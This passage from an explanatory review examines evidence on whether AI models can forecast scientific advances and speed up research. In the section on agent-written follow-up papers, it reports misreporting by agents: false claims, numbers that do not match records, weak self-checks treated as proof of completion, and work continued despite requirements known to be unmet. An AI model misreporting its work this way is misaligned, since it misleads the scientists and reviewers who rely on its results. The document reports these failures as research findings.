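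BrainBench had found that models' confidence did track their accuracy. The two studies may conflict because they measured confidence differently. BrainBench derived it from each model's internal probabilities, while SciPredict asked each model to rate its own confidence.

Models also did better on questions that experts rated as predictable, so an expert could decide which questions are worth giving to a model. Experts could also supply background information. Facts chosen by specialists raised the models' accuracy by about 3 points, whereas background that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it. The experts in the study worked without models, so the study didn't test how well experts and models would do together.

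### Forecasting dated advances

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on a much larger scale. They collected 4,760 advances in eight fields, dated from January 2024 to March 2026, and turned them into more than 17,000 questions. These are GPT-5.4's results for advances that came after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end:

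| Question | GPT-5.4 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Will this advance happen by a given date? | 49.1% correct | 50% |
| Which of four methods will achieve it? | 79.2% correct | 25% |
| What method could achieve it? (written answer) | 5.0 out of 10 | – |
| When will it become public? | Median error of 6.5 months, too late | – |

GPT-5.4 was good at recognising the right method from a list, as the models tested on BrainBench were at recognising the real abstract. It was much worse at coming up with the method itself. Its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the scientists did, although many were plausible.

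The questions may partly explain the low score of 49.1%. GPT-5.4 also got only about 50% right on advances from before its cutoff, so the difficulty is not only in predicting the future. The "yes" questions come from published papers, and the "no" questions are altered versions of the same claims. Few very specific claims, such as one about a particular pattern of side effects from a new type of painkiller in mice, come true by a given date. "No" is therefore usually the sensible forecast for such a claim, but 43% of the claims in this collection came true.

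The late dates have a similar explanation. The models were not told that every advance in the collection had happened by March 2026. Suppose an advance is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next four years. A sensible forecaster would guess the midpoint, two years from now. If the test includes only advances that arrived within the first year, they will have taken six months on average, and she will seem 18 months too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues also report that always guessing the average date of the later advances beats every model, but nobody could have known that average beforehand.

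The comparison with people covered only one model, GPT-4o, and 100 advances in AI. Given the same evidence, people got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right and GPT-4o got 52.5%. On multiple-choice questions, the scores were 67% and 40%. These results don't show that people are better than current systems, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and got only 53% of the multiple-choice questions right on the full collection, compared with 79% for GPT-5.4. The comparison may also have been unfair to GPT-4o, because participants answered after many of the advances had become public. They were told to skip any they recognised, but knowing how AI had developed in the meantime could still have helped them with the rest.

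### When the answer leaks

Leakage occurs when a forecaster has information about the outcome that it should not have. A model may have been trained on the paper that reports the outcome, or its search tool may return an article written after the event. The score then measures memory or searching instead of forecasting.

Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a search tool restricted to information from before its cutoff, and its score for predicting the dates of later advances rose by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they removed the restriction, the score rose by another 0.44. Most of that second gain presumably came from the model finding the dates rather than predicting them.

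Researchers usually guard against leakage by testing models on events after their training cutoff and turning off web search, as Sehwag and colleagues did. But cutoffs can be later than researchers assume. OpenAI lists August 2025 as the cutoff for GPT-5.2, one of the models tested on SciPredict, so its training data could have included some of the benchmark's papers. Leakage raises scores, however, so it can't explain why the models did so badly.

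Researchers can also compare results before and after the cutoff. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions about methods was about 4 points lower for later advances, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 6 points lower. If the later questions were equally hard, these drops are a rough upper limit on how much the models gained from having read about the earlier advances. For BrainBench, Luo and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorised the abstracts and found none.

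Leaks are harder to prevent when models search old news, because a web page can keep its original date after someone edits it. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested models on 334 questions using news collected afterwards with a date filter, and on another 130 using articles saved the day each question opened. The models did not do significantly better with the filtered news, which suggests that little had leaked. *AI forecasting in 2026* is more sceptical of such tests in general, and of claims of superforecaster-level accuracy that rest on questions whose answers were already known.

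### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

The safest way to test AI forecasters is to use questions about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuously updated test, uses such questions, which Epoch AI notes removes the risk that the answers were in the models' training data. The test's "market" questions come from prediction platforms, and its "dataset" questions are about how published statistics, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts, will change.

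Models have improved quickly on such questions. On Lu's questions from 2024, the best model, o3, was still significantly less accurate than expert forecasters. In late 2025, superforecasters led the best models on ForecastBench by 0.017 Brier points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported this gap and predicted that it would close around November 2026. It seems to have closed sooner. The institute's July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, combines several models and ranks above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

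"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. Cassi's p-value is 0.41, so there is hardly any sign of a difference. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries are between 0.14 and 0.16, so there could easily be a modest gap.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for question difficulty to compare them with current AI systems, but acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The institute plans to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026. A reader commenting on the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the comparison favours the humans in one respect, because it sets a single AI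 entry against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of its members.

A stronger objection is that the market questions come with the current market price, which a forecaster could simply copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. A program that only copied the price would therefore be hard to tell from the best entrants. Most questions about research have no market price to copy.

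On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. This is a clear change from mid-2025, when Metaculus's professional forecasters were about 20 points ahead of the bots on the platform's own scale, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. But the cup is open to anyone, and Hindustan Times points out that its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. The cup also gives the most points to entrants whose forecasts are closest to the outcome for longest, which suits a program that can check the news at any hour.

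Neither contest provides much evidence about how well AI models forecast scientific discovery. The cup covered four months, with questions on oil prices, data-centre laws and a hantavirus outbreak. Even a question classed as biology may have little to do with research. One in Lu's collection was whether more than 80% of the influenza samples tested in the United States would be influenza A. Past seasons are a good guide to that, but there is no such record for predicting whether a new class of antibiotics will work in patients. ForecastBench also uses only yes-or-no questions, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes, while many scientific forecasts need a range.

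Astral Codex Ten reports that models also did significantly worse on conditional forecasts when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier.

### Forecasting with a model's help

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, the best-known experiment on assisted forecasting, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 991 people to one of three AI assistants and gave everyone the same six forecasting questions. Two of the assistants used GPT-4. One was instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group's assistant was an older, weaker model that would not give forecasts.

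Both GPT-4 assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. Surprisingly, the deliberately bad assistant helped about as much as the good one, partly because of one question with extreme answers. Without that question, the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one. Even so, most of the benefit seems to have come from having a capable model that would suggest a number, whatever its style of reasoning.

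The study found no consistent evidence that weaker forecasters gained more, or that using the same assistant made people's forecasts too similar for averaging them to help. Its six questions are too few to settle either point. The participants were ordinary people rather than scientists, so the size of their gain is weak evidence of how much a model would help a virologist forecast virology.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. This makes future comparisons of human and AI forecasts harder to interpret, because a "human" forecast may include a lot of work done by a model.

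### Simulated expert panels

A Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, ran the procedure with language models instead of human experts. Each "expert" was a separate run of the same model with a different description in its prompt. For a study of cybersecurity, one prompt described a malware analyst from an antivirus laboratory, another a former intelligence analyst and another a compliance officer. Every run received the same evidence, and another run summarised the answers between rounds. The researchers usually averaged the final estimates.

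Researchers have mostly used simulated expert panels to estimate the risks of AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines a simulated panel with a human one. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of human experts' on average. However, the simulated experts' risk estimates sometimes fell as the assumed AI model became able to do harder tasks, which makes little sense, while the human experts' estimates rose steadily.

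A model's agreement with human forecasters is evidence of its accuracy only to the extent that those forecasters are accurate. In one study that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth. A panel of GPT-5.1 runs differed from one of them by only 5.0 points, and therefore from the other by at least 11.6.

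Lorenz and Fritz also tested simulated panels on a question from natural science, how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050, under strong warming, the human experts' median was 120 mm and the simulated panels' medians were about 65 mm. The medians differed even though the expert study came out before the models' training cutoffs and may have been in their training data. When the researchers added newer observations to the evidence, GPT-5.1's medians fell by a further 11–28%. Being able to update a panel so easily is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the original estimates were right.

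Lorenz and Fritz could check the models' predictions of AI agents' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks, and there the models did well. Given the other agents' scores, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were typically off by about 5 points, while simple averages were off by 12–20. However, the simulated experts' ranges contained the true score in only 39–80% of cases.

#### Why their consensus is weak evidence

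Five virologists who agree have at least been to different laboratories. Five runs of one model have the same training data, so a gap or bias in those data affects them all. If each of *n* forecasters has an error with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, then:

Variance of the average error = *σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If the errors of five forecasters have a correlation of 0.3, their average is about as accurate as that of 2.3 independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.9, that number falls to 1.09, and increasing the panel to a thousand runs would raise it only to 1.11. These correlations are illustrative, but they show why adding more characters to the prompt can't make up for using one model.

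In Lorenz and Fritz's reproduction of the study by Barrett and colleagues, the choice of model affected the estimates more than the choice of "expert" did. In the first round, different "experts" on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same "expert" on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the difference between "experts" on the same model fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. In another of the studies, replacing all five specialists with identical "superforecasters" changed the estimates by only 2 or 3 points.

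Discussion between copies doesn't seem to help either. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models answer 202 forecasting questions, read each other's reasons, and answer again. Error fell by about 4% when the three were different models with the same information, but didn't fall when they were copies of one model.

Organisers who use a simulated panel should therefore run it on several companies' models and report how far the models differ, preferably before the models receive any feedback. Even this will understate the uncertainty, because the companies train on much of the same text. Jackson and colleagues add that asking AI models to estimate the risks of AI is somewhat circular. Asking them how much AI will speed up science has the same problem. Their training data probably include many published human forecasts, so a simulated panel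 that repeats those forecasts does not confirm them.

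## Whether test results carry over to research

Suppose novices using AI models match experts on a set of biology tests. A forecaster who concludes from this that biological research will speed up must make four more assumptions, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

| Premise | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|
| The tests measure what experts contribute to research | People who score well on the tests do no better research than people who score badly |
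| The gain survives in real projects | In a randomised trial, working scientists with models finish no sooner and get no better results than those without |
| Expertise is the scarce input | Laboratories that hire more experts produce no more, because their projects are waiting for equipment, patients or money |
| The other inputs can expand | Laboratories have more good projects than they can run, and funders, suppliers and regulators don't keep up |

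Even a perfect score on every test might not make any of these premises more likely. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is some evidence that gains shrink outside written tests, although its participants were novices. Whether expertise is scarce depends on the laboratory rather than the model. If a group of virologists already waits months for time on its only electron microscope, an AI system as good as another virologist would mostly make the wait longer.

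### Tacit knowledge

Experts also rely on tacit knowledge, skill learned through practice that novices in the laboratory trial may have lacked. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces this version of the idea to Michael Polanyi, who argued in 1966 that scientific advances depend on learned practices and unstated standards as well as explicit methods. If much of what experts contribute is tacit, a written test measures only part of it.

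Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that tacit knowledge limits what models can do. She describes knowledge held by individuals, who may not realise that a habit of theirs is essential to an experiment, knowledge held by a team, which tends to disappear when the team breaks up, and knowledge that is part of how an institution organises its work. Written protocols also need adapting to local water, equipment and materials. In one of her examples, a Soviet plant had detailed protocols but could not reproduce another institute's product until the original scientists came to work there. Adapting the process to the site took three more years.

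Working scientists report something similar. Guo (2026) interviewed 12 people who do hands-on work in fields such as nuclear fusion, primate cognition and biochemistry. They said they didn't use AI more because the consequences of mistakes would be too serious, AI was awkward to use where they worked, and it could not match human tacit knowledge. The sample is small, and people may overrate how hard they are to replace.

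Tacit knowledge also includes judgement about what is worth doing. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes an argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly through conversations in small expert groups, which language models can't currently join. A newcomer who has read every paper in a field may still not know which results specialists privately distrust.

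The opposing view is that tacit knowledge is mostly knowledge nobody has written down yet. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* summarises a 2025 RAND paper in which Brent and McKelvey argue that tacit knowledge breaks down into separate capabilities, many of which a model could explain in words. For example, an expert's "feel" for healthy cells might be a judgement about their shape, how crowded they are and the colour of the liquid around them.

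*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that models can infer experts' unstated rules from their decisions and pass those rules on to novices, so experts might not have to provide the explanation themselves. This requires a record of those decisions, which few laboratories keep for bench work.

Some of the disagreement is only about what "tacit knowledge" means. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that models can acquire tacit knowledge, but uses a philosopher's definition, under which it consists of rules that a system represents implicitly and that affect its behaviour. A model could have tacit knowledge of grammar in this sense and still be unable to help with pipetting.

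The cloning task in the laboratory trial partly supports both sides. Better advice in writing could have corrected the unworkable plans that Rodriguez and colleagues found, but most participants with sound plans still failed.

### The bottleneck formula

Even if a model could replace an expert completely, the effect on a project would depend on how much of the project it sped up. Suppose AI makes a share *f* of the project's time go *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The project then takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of its original time, so:

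Overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up 30% of a project tenfold, the whole project goes 1/(0.7 + 0.03) = 1.37 times as fast. If that 30% took no time at all, the speedup would be only 1/0.7 = 1.43.

| Share of time that AI speeds up | That part goes 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
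| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

Doubling the speed of 60% of a project saves as much time as making 30% of it instant. Forecasters should therefore care at least as much about how many parts of a project AI can help with as about how good it is at any one part, which is mostly what benchmarks measure. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, similarly argues that even a hundredfold speedup of some AI research tasks would achieve little if many other bottlenecks remained.

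The time a scientist spends checking the AI's work reduces the gain further. In the first example, if checking takes 10% of the project's original time, the speedup falls from 1.37 to 1.20, and if it takes 27%, the speedup disappears.

The main objection to using the formula for forecasts is that it compares two versions of the same project, whereas people can change which projects they attempt when expert work takes less time. Suppose a study takes a biologist three months of analysis and another seven months of waiting for animals to age. If AI makes her analysis ten times faster, the study takes 7.3 months instead of ten, the same modest speedup of 1.37. But each study now needs only about nine days of her time, so she could run ten of them with the effort that one used to take. Running ten would also require enough money, space and animals, so the objection depends on the premise that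 other inputs can expand.

A laboratory could also produce more by choosing better experiments. If it can afford to test 20 compounds a year and one usually works, advice that raised this to two would double its output without speeding up any test. A small laboratory might attempt a study that it would not have started without a statistician.

This is a good objection, so 1.43 is not a limit on how much AI could speed up a field. But the objection depends on AI proposing projects worth the cost of testing. Stanford HAI points out that scientists are unlikely to pay for an experiment on an AI-generated hypothesis unless they have good reason to expect a finding.

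### Agents working on unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents could do a whole research project. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data a model receives. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

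The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their early hypotheses resembled the authors'. But they abandoned these hypotheses after testing them on small datasets, many of which were artificial or hand-picked, and settled for weaker claims. The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and found many of the faults that the authors later complained about. They mostly responded by adding caveats, and both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

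People wrote the research questions and intervened three times during the runs: to fix a software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. They did this without telling the agents how to answer the questions.

Twelve of the project's collaborators made predictions before seeing the results. They gave a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept", which was reasonable. They were less accurate about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agent to get stuck on errors it could not resolve.

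Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the scores were far from borderline, and the AI reviewers that the agents consulted made many of the same criticisms. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, the agent found better data but still made no original contribution.

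Despite these failures, agents could still help a scientist who chooses the hypotheses, decides when to give up on them, and leaves the engineering to an agent. If engineering took 60% of her time and the agent made it ten times faster, the formula gives an overall speedup of 2.17, not counting time spent checking the agent's work. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

### Follow-up papers in computational science

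A larger study gave agents more direction. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, almost all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 proposals covered fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and computational chemistry, and required only computer work. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, the direction to pursue and the conditions for success, and they had no time limit.

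Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. Of these papers, 114 failed an integrity check for false claims and numbers that did not match the records. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

Requiring every condition to be met makes the result look worse than it is. Astra met 84% of the individual conditions about the research itself. If a paper had 20 such conditions and met each one independently 84% of the time, it would meet all 20 only 3% of the time. More papers also fell short on files or records (128) than on the scientific targets (83). With a pass mark of 90% instead of 100%, Astra met the scientists' conditions for success on four of the 15 projects.

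Astra was also the AI judge that graded the papers, using conditions that the scientists had reviewed and edited. It may have graded its own papers too leniently, though it still failed all 15 of them overall.

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 attempts to see what went wrong. In 58 of them, the agent accepted a weak check as proof that its work was complete. One agent, for example, planned a set of experiments, left four of them off its schedule, and then used the same schedule to confirm that nothing was missing. In 34 attempts, the agent detected that it had not met a requirement but continued, much as the agents in the NeurIPS experiment had.

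The two studies used different standards for honesty, and their results seem to conflict. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts by Opus 4.8 to deceive reviewers, but the same model failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check on all 15 papers. A paper could fail that check because its text did not match its code, even if the agent was not trying to mislead anyone. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment also had instructions to double-check their assistants' work, and they caught five false or invented results before the final drafts.

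A mistake in a paper can harm a reader who relies on it as much as a lie can, and neither may be visible in the text. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 117 computer-science papers written by agents. When an AI reviewer saw only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored about as well as the average human submission to a major conference. After further reviews, including some that examined the underlying files, none of the 117 met the standard of a top conference. A scientist who uses such a system therefore has to check its files as well as its paper, which takes more time.

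### What scientists think of AI's ideas

The agents in these studies began with a question from a scientist. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions within a broad area and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers low for novelty and generality.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest source of human opinions. The researchers gave 26 models the puzzle and background from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked for hypotheses. They asked the scientists who wrote the papers to rate the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and to say whether they would adopt them. The study collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

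The ratings averaged near the middle of the scale and were lowest in social science. The models also proposed "null" hypotheses, which state that something has no effect, less often than the scientists did. Bao and colleagues think this is because journals publish few null results and laboratories seldom record the ideas they tried and abandoned. If so, a model could suggest an experiment that every specialist already knows will fail. This kind of tacit knowledge matters even for work done entirely on a computer.

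Nobody carried out the ideas, so the ratings can't show how many would have worked. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated ideas lost most of their apparent novelty once researchers put them into practice. The ratings may also have understated the quality of the models' ideas. Scientists preferred ideas similar to their own, and senior scientists were less willing to adopt the AI's ideas even when they rated the quality equally highly. An original idea might have done badly for both reasons.

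The puzzle also came from a paper written by humans, so the study tested whether the models could suggest an answer to a good question but not whether they could find a good question themselves.

AI judges were poor substitutes for the scientists. Their ratings had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did considerably better. When shown two ideas in biology, it agreed with the scientist about which was more novel 69% of the time. Two human reviewers of the same conference submissions agreed on which was better 61% of the time. These tasks differ too much to show that the model has better taste than a reviewer. But the model's result does suggest that some scientific judgement can be learned from examples, which supports the view that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than it seems.

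### Confirmed results

AI has also contributed to successful research, including the three mathematical results in METR's count for 2026. Mathematicians had already posed those problems and judged them important. They can check a complete proof without an experiment, sometimes with software.

Google's AI Co-Scientist generates hypotheses and helps design experiments, but its ideas still needed laboratory tests. Stanford HAI reports that experiments have supported the system's output in three biomedical areas. It describes the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as short.

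| Work | What people supplied | Who or what checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unpublished AI questions (Kirgis and colleagues) | The questions, a software fix, extra time and a request for clearer writing | The original authors | Two rejections |
| 15 follow-up projects (Lee and colleagues) | The direction, code, data and conditions for success | An AI judge using conditions that scientists had reviewed | No paper met every condition |
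| AI research ideas (Bao and colleagues) | The puzzle and its background | Authors of the original papers, without experiments | Middling ratings |
| Open problems in mathematics | The problems | Mathematicians or proof-checking software | Three results in METR's count |
| AI Co-Scientist (Stanford HAI) | Laboratory tests | Experiments | Support in three biomedical areas |

The successes are not a fair sample, because people are more likely to announce a proof than a failed attempt at one. They show that AI can contribute to real discoveries, but not how often it does so or how much it costs. The studies by Kirgis and Lee and their colleagues are better evidence on reliability because they report every attempt in their main experiments.

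### Mathematics, computational science and laboratory biology

A lead over experts on a test is most informative in mathematics, particularly for proving statements that someone has already chosen. Test problems and research problems of this kind have much the same form, and mathematicians need few materials besides computing power, so all four premises are fairly close to true. They hold less well for deciding which theorems are worth proving or for inventing a new theory. If AI produces proofs faster than mathematicians can read them, checking could also limit progress wherever software can't do it.

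How well test results carry over to research in computational science depends on whether the project has a clear measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues cite several experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks with a fixed score, such as training a small language model more quickly. An agent's lead over experts on a similar benchmark is good evidence about how it will do at that kind of work. But about half of the projects in Lee and colleagues' study were exploratory. In one, the agent had to find out where a theory of plasma behaviour breaks down and which of its assumptions fails first. It had to decide which simulations would answer the question, without a score to check its choices against.

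Laboratory biology has the same difficulty, and its experiments also take longer and cost more. A biologist who chooses a bad experiment may lose months, while an agent can replace a bad simulation the same afternoon. Biologists also need practical skill, suitable materials and often help from colleagues. Stanford HAI finds that AI's clearest breakthroughs so far have come in fields with plenty of good existing data, including structural biology, which studies the shapes of molecules such as proteins. Test results may therefore carry over better to predicting a protein's shape than to finding out what the protein does in a living animal.

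A model's lead on the Virology Capabilities Test is reasonable evidence that it could help a virologist work out why an experiment failed. It is much weaker evidence about how soon she will finish her project, and almost no evidence about how many new antiviral drugs regulators will approve in the next ten years.

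## How much a new result should change a forecast

Bayes' rule turns phrases such as "reasonable evidence" and "weak evidence" into numbers. It is simplest to use with odds:

Odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the forecast, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

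### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that by 2032 AI will halve the time a typical project takes in her field of biology. Her odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. She then reads that novices using AI models have outscored experts on a written test. She thinks this result was 90% likely if AI will halve project times and 60% likely if it won't, since models can be good at written questions without speeding up projects. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so her odds rise to 0.375 and her forecast to 27%.

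Next, a laboratory trial finds no significant benefit for novices. She gives that result a 50% chance if AI is going to halve project times and 80% if it isn't. Multiplying her odds by the ratio, 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, lowers them to 0.234 and her forecast to 19%. Someone who had heard only about the trial would have gone from 20% to 14%.

People most often leave out the 60%, which is the chance of a novice win if AI turns out to be good at tests and not much else. A novice win is consistent with that outcome as well as with AI transforming biology. If the forecaster had used 30% instead of 60%, her forecast would have risen to 43%, and if she had used 85%, it would have risen only to 21%.

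### Likelihoods from a real trial

For a randomised trial, some of the probabilities can be calculated from the trial's size. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of finishing, and so a 64% chance of missing one. If models made no difference, a trial using the usual 5% threshold would find nothing significant about 95% of the time. The null result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.64/0.95 = 0.67 for a doubling compared with no effect. For a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the ratio is 0.27/0.95 = 0.28. Someone who had considered a tripling and no effect equally likely should now give the tripling a 22% chance.

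These ratios are about novices in one laboratory. The forecaster wants to know about project times, and the evidence weakens on the way there. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that models already double novices' odds if AI is going to halve project times, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The null result then had these probabilities:

If AI will halve project times: 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.70

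If it won't: 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.83

The ratio is 0.85, so her forecast falls from 27% to 24% instead of 19%. Her original ratio of 0.625 was too far from 1 for a trial this small, unless she expected models to triple the odds. In that case, the same calculation gives 0.60.

"Not significant" also leaves out details, such as the better results in cell culture, that could change these ratios.

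### Results that overlap and results that everyone expected

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices beat experts on three of four tests. Largely the same people used the same models to answer similar questions, so once the novices have won on one test, another win is likely whatever happens to project times. If the forecaster gives the first win a ratio of 1.5, and puts the probability of each further win at 95% if the event she is forecasting happens and 90% if it doesn't, each further win has a ratio of only 1.06. All three wins together then raise her forecast from 20% to 29%. If she counted each win separately, with a ratio of 1.5, her forecast would rise to 46%.

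Under Bayes' rule, she can multiply the ratios only if each one takes the earlier results into account. So before using the 50% and 80% for the laboratory trial, she should ask how likely a null result was, given that novices with similar models had already done well on written tests.

She must also count the test that the novices lost. On the figures above, a loss had a 5% chance in one case and a 10% chance in the other, so counting it would halve her odds and lower her forecast to 17%, below where she started. Those figures are probably too extreme, given how few questions the novices answered, but they show why one surprise can outweigh several expected results.

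The more a forecaster expected a result, the less it can change her forecast. Her new forecast can't be higher than the old one divided by the probability she gave the result. If she was 95% sure that novices would win, a win can raise her forecast from 20% to at most 0.20/0.95 = 21%. By 2026, models had beaten experts on so many written biology tests that one more such result should barely change the forecast of anyone who had followed the earlier results, though it could reasonably change the forecast of someone who hadn't.

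The same arithmetic can check her original figures. They gave a novice win a 66% chance (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6). A win would raise her forecast to 27%, and a loss would lower it to 6%. Weighted by the probability of each result, these average 20%, her starting forecast. If she had expected to raise her forecast whatever the result, she should have raised it before seeing the result.

### Changing one's mind about the experts

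When novices with models outscore virologists, the result should barely change how much virologists' forecasts are trusted. Whether virologists forecast well is a separate hypothesis that needs its own likelihood ratio. That ratio is close to 1 because virologists who forecast well would be about as likely to lose such a test as those who forecast badly.

A poor forecasting record is direct evidence that a panel is miscalibrated. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that an expert panel is well calibrated or that it underestimates AI so much that events it gives a 10% chance happen 30% of the time. The panel gives an AI result a 10% chance, and it happens. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.1 = 3, so she should now be 75% sure that the panel underestimates AI. The next time the panel gives an AI result a 10% chance, she should give it a 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25% chance.

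Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* judged that most of the median forecasts from AI Digest's respondents looked pretty good. A good record like this is also a reason to take the same people's next one-year forecasts of benchmark scores fairly seriously.

The correction should apply only to the kind of question the record covers, because forecasters have tended to underestimate models' test scores but overestimate how much models help people.

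### The 2025 study of epidemic risk

Some organisers ask experts in advance how a possible result would change their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some capability, such as a particular score on a test, by early 2026.

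The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year at first and at 1.5% under several of the scenarios, including one in which AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The generalists gave similar answers.

According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 could already do so in April 2025. A model released about ten months before the survey could beat the typical individual virologist, but SecureBio had not yet published the comparison.

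This prediction was badly wrong, which is evidence that the panel did not know how capable models were. It is much weaker evidence against the 1.5% forecast, because forecasters were told to assume the result when they made it. A biosecurity expert could be bad at predicting AI progress and still judge correctly what a given capability would lead to.

But experts who expected AI to match the top team in the 2030s may have pictured a system that could also plan a project and correct a beginner's mistakes at the bench. o3 matched the team without being such a system. The experts' 1.5% may therefore have been a sensible forecast for the AI they pictured but too high for o3, which met the condition.

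TIME's headline suggested that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. The factor of five comes from experts saying they would raise a forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%. Such a revision can be larger than the effect of the capability itself. If AI matches a top team years earlier than expected, that also suggests faster progress in everything else AI does, and some of the extra risk may come from that broader progress.

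In the same study, the experts' median was 1.25% when they assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, which is lower than the 1.5% they gave for a high score on a written test. This seems odd, since a high score is worrying mainly because it might mean that more people could do such work. The difference is small and the medians are uncertain, so the experts may have regarded both as "about 1%". That would still suggest that they didn't distinguish much between a test result and a change in what people can do.

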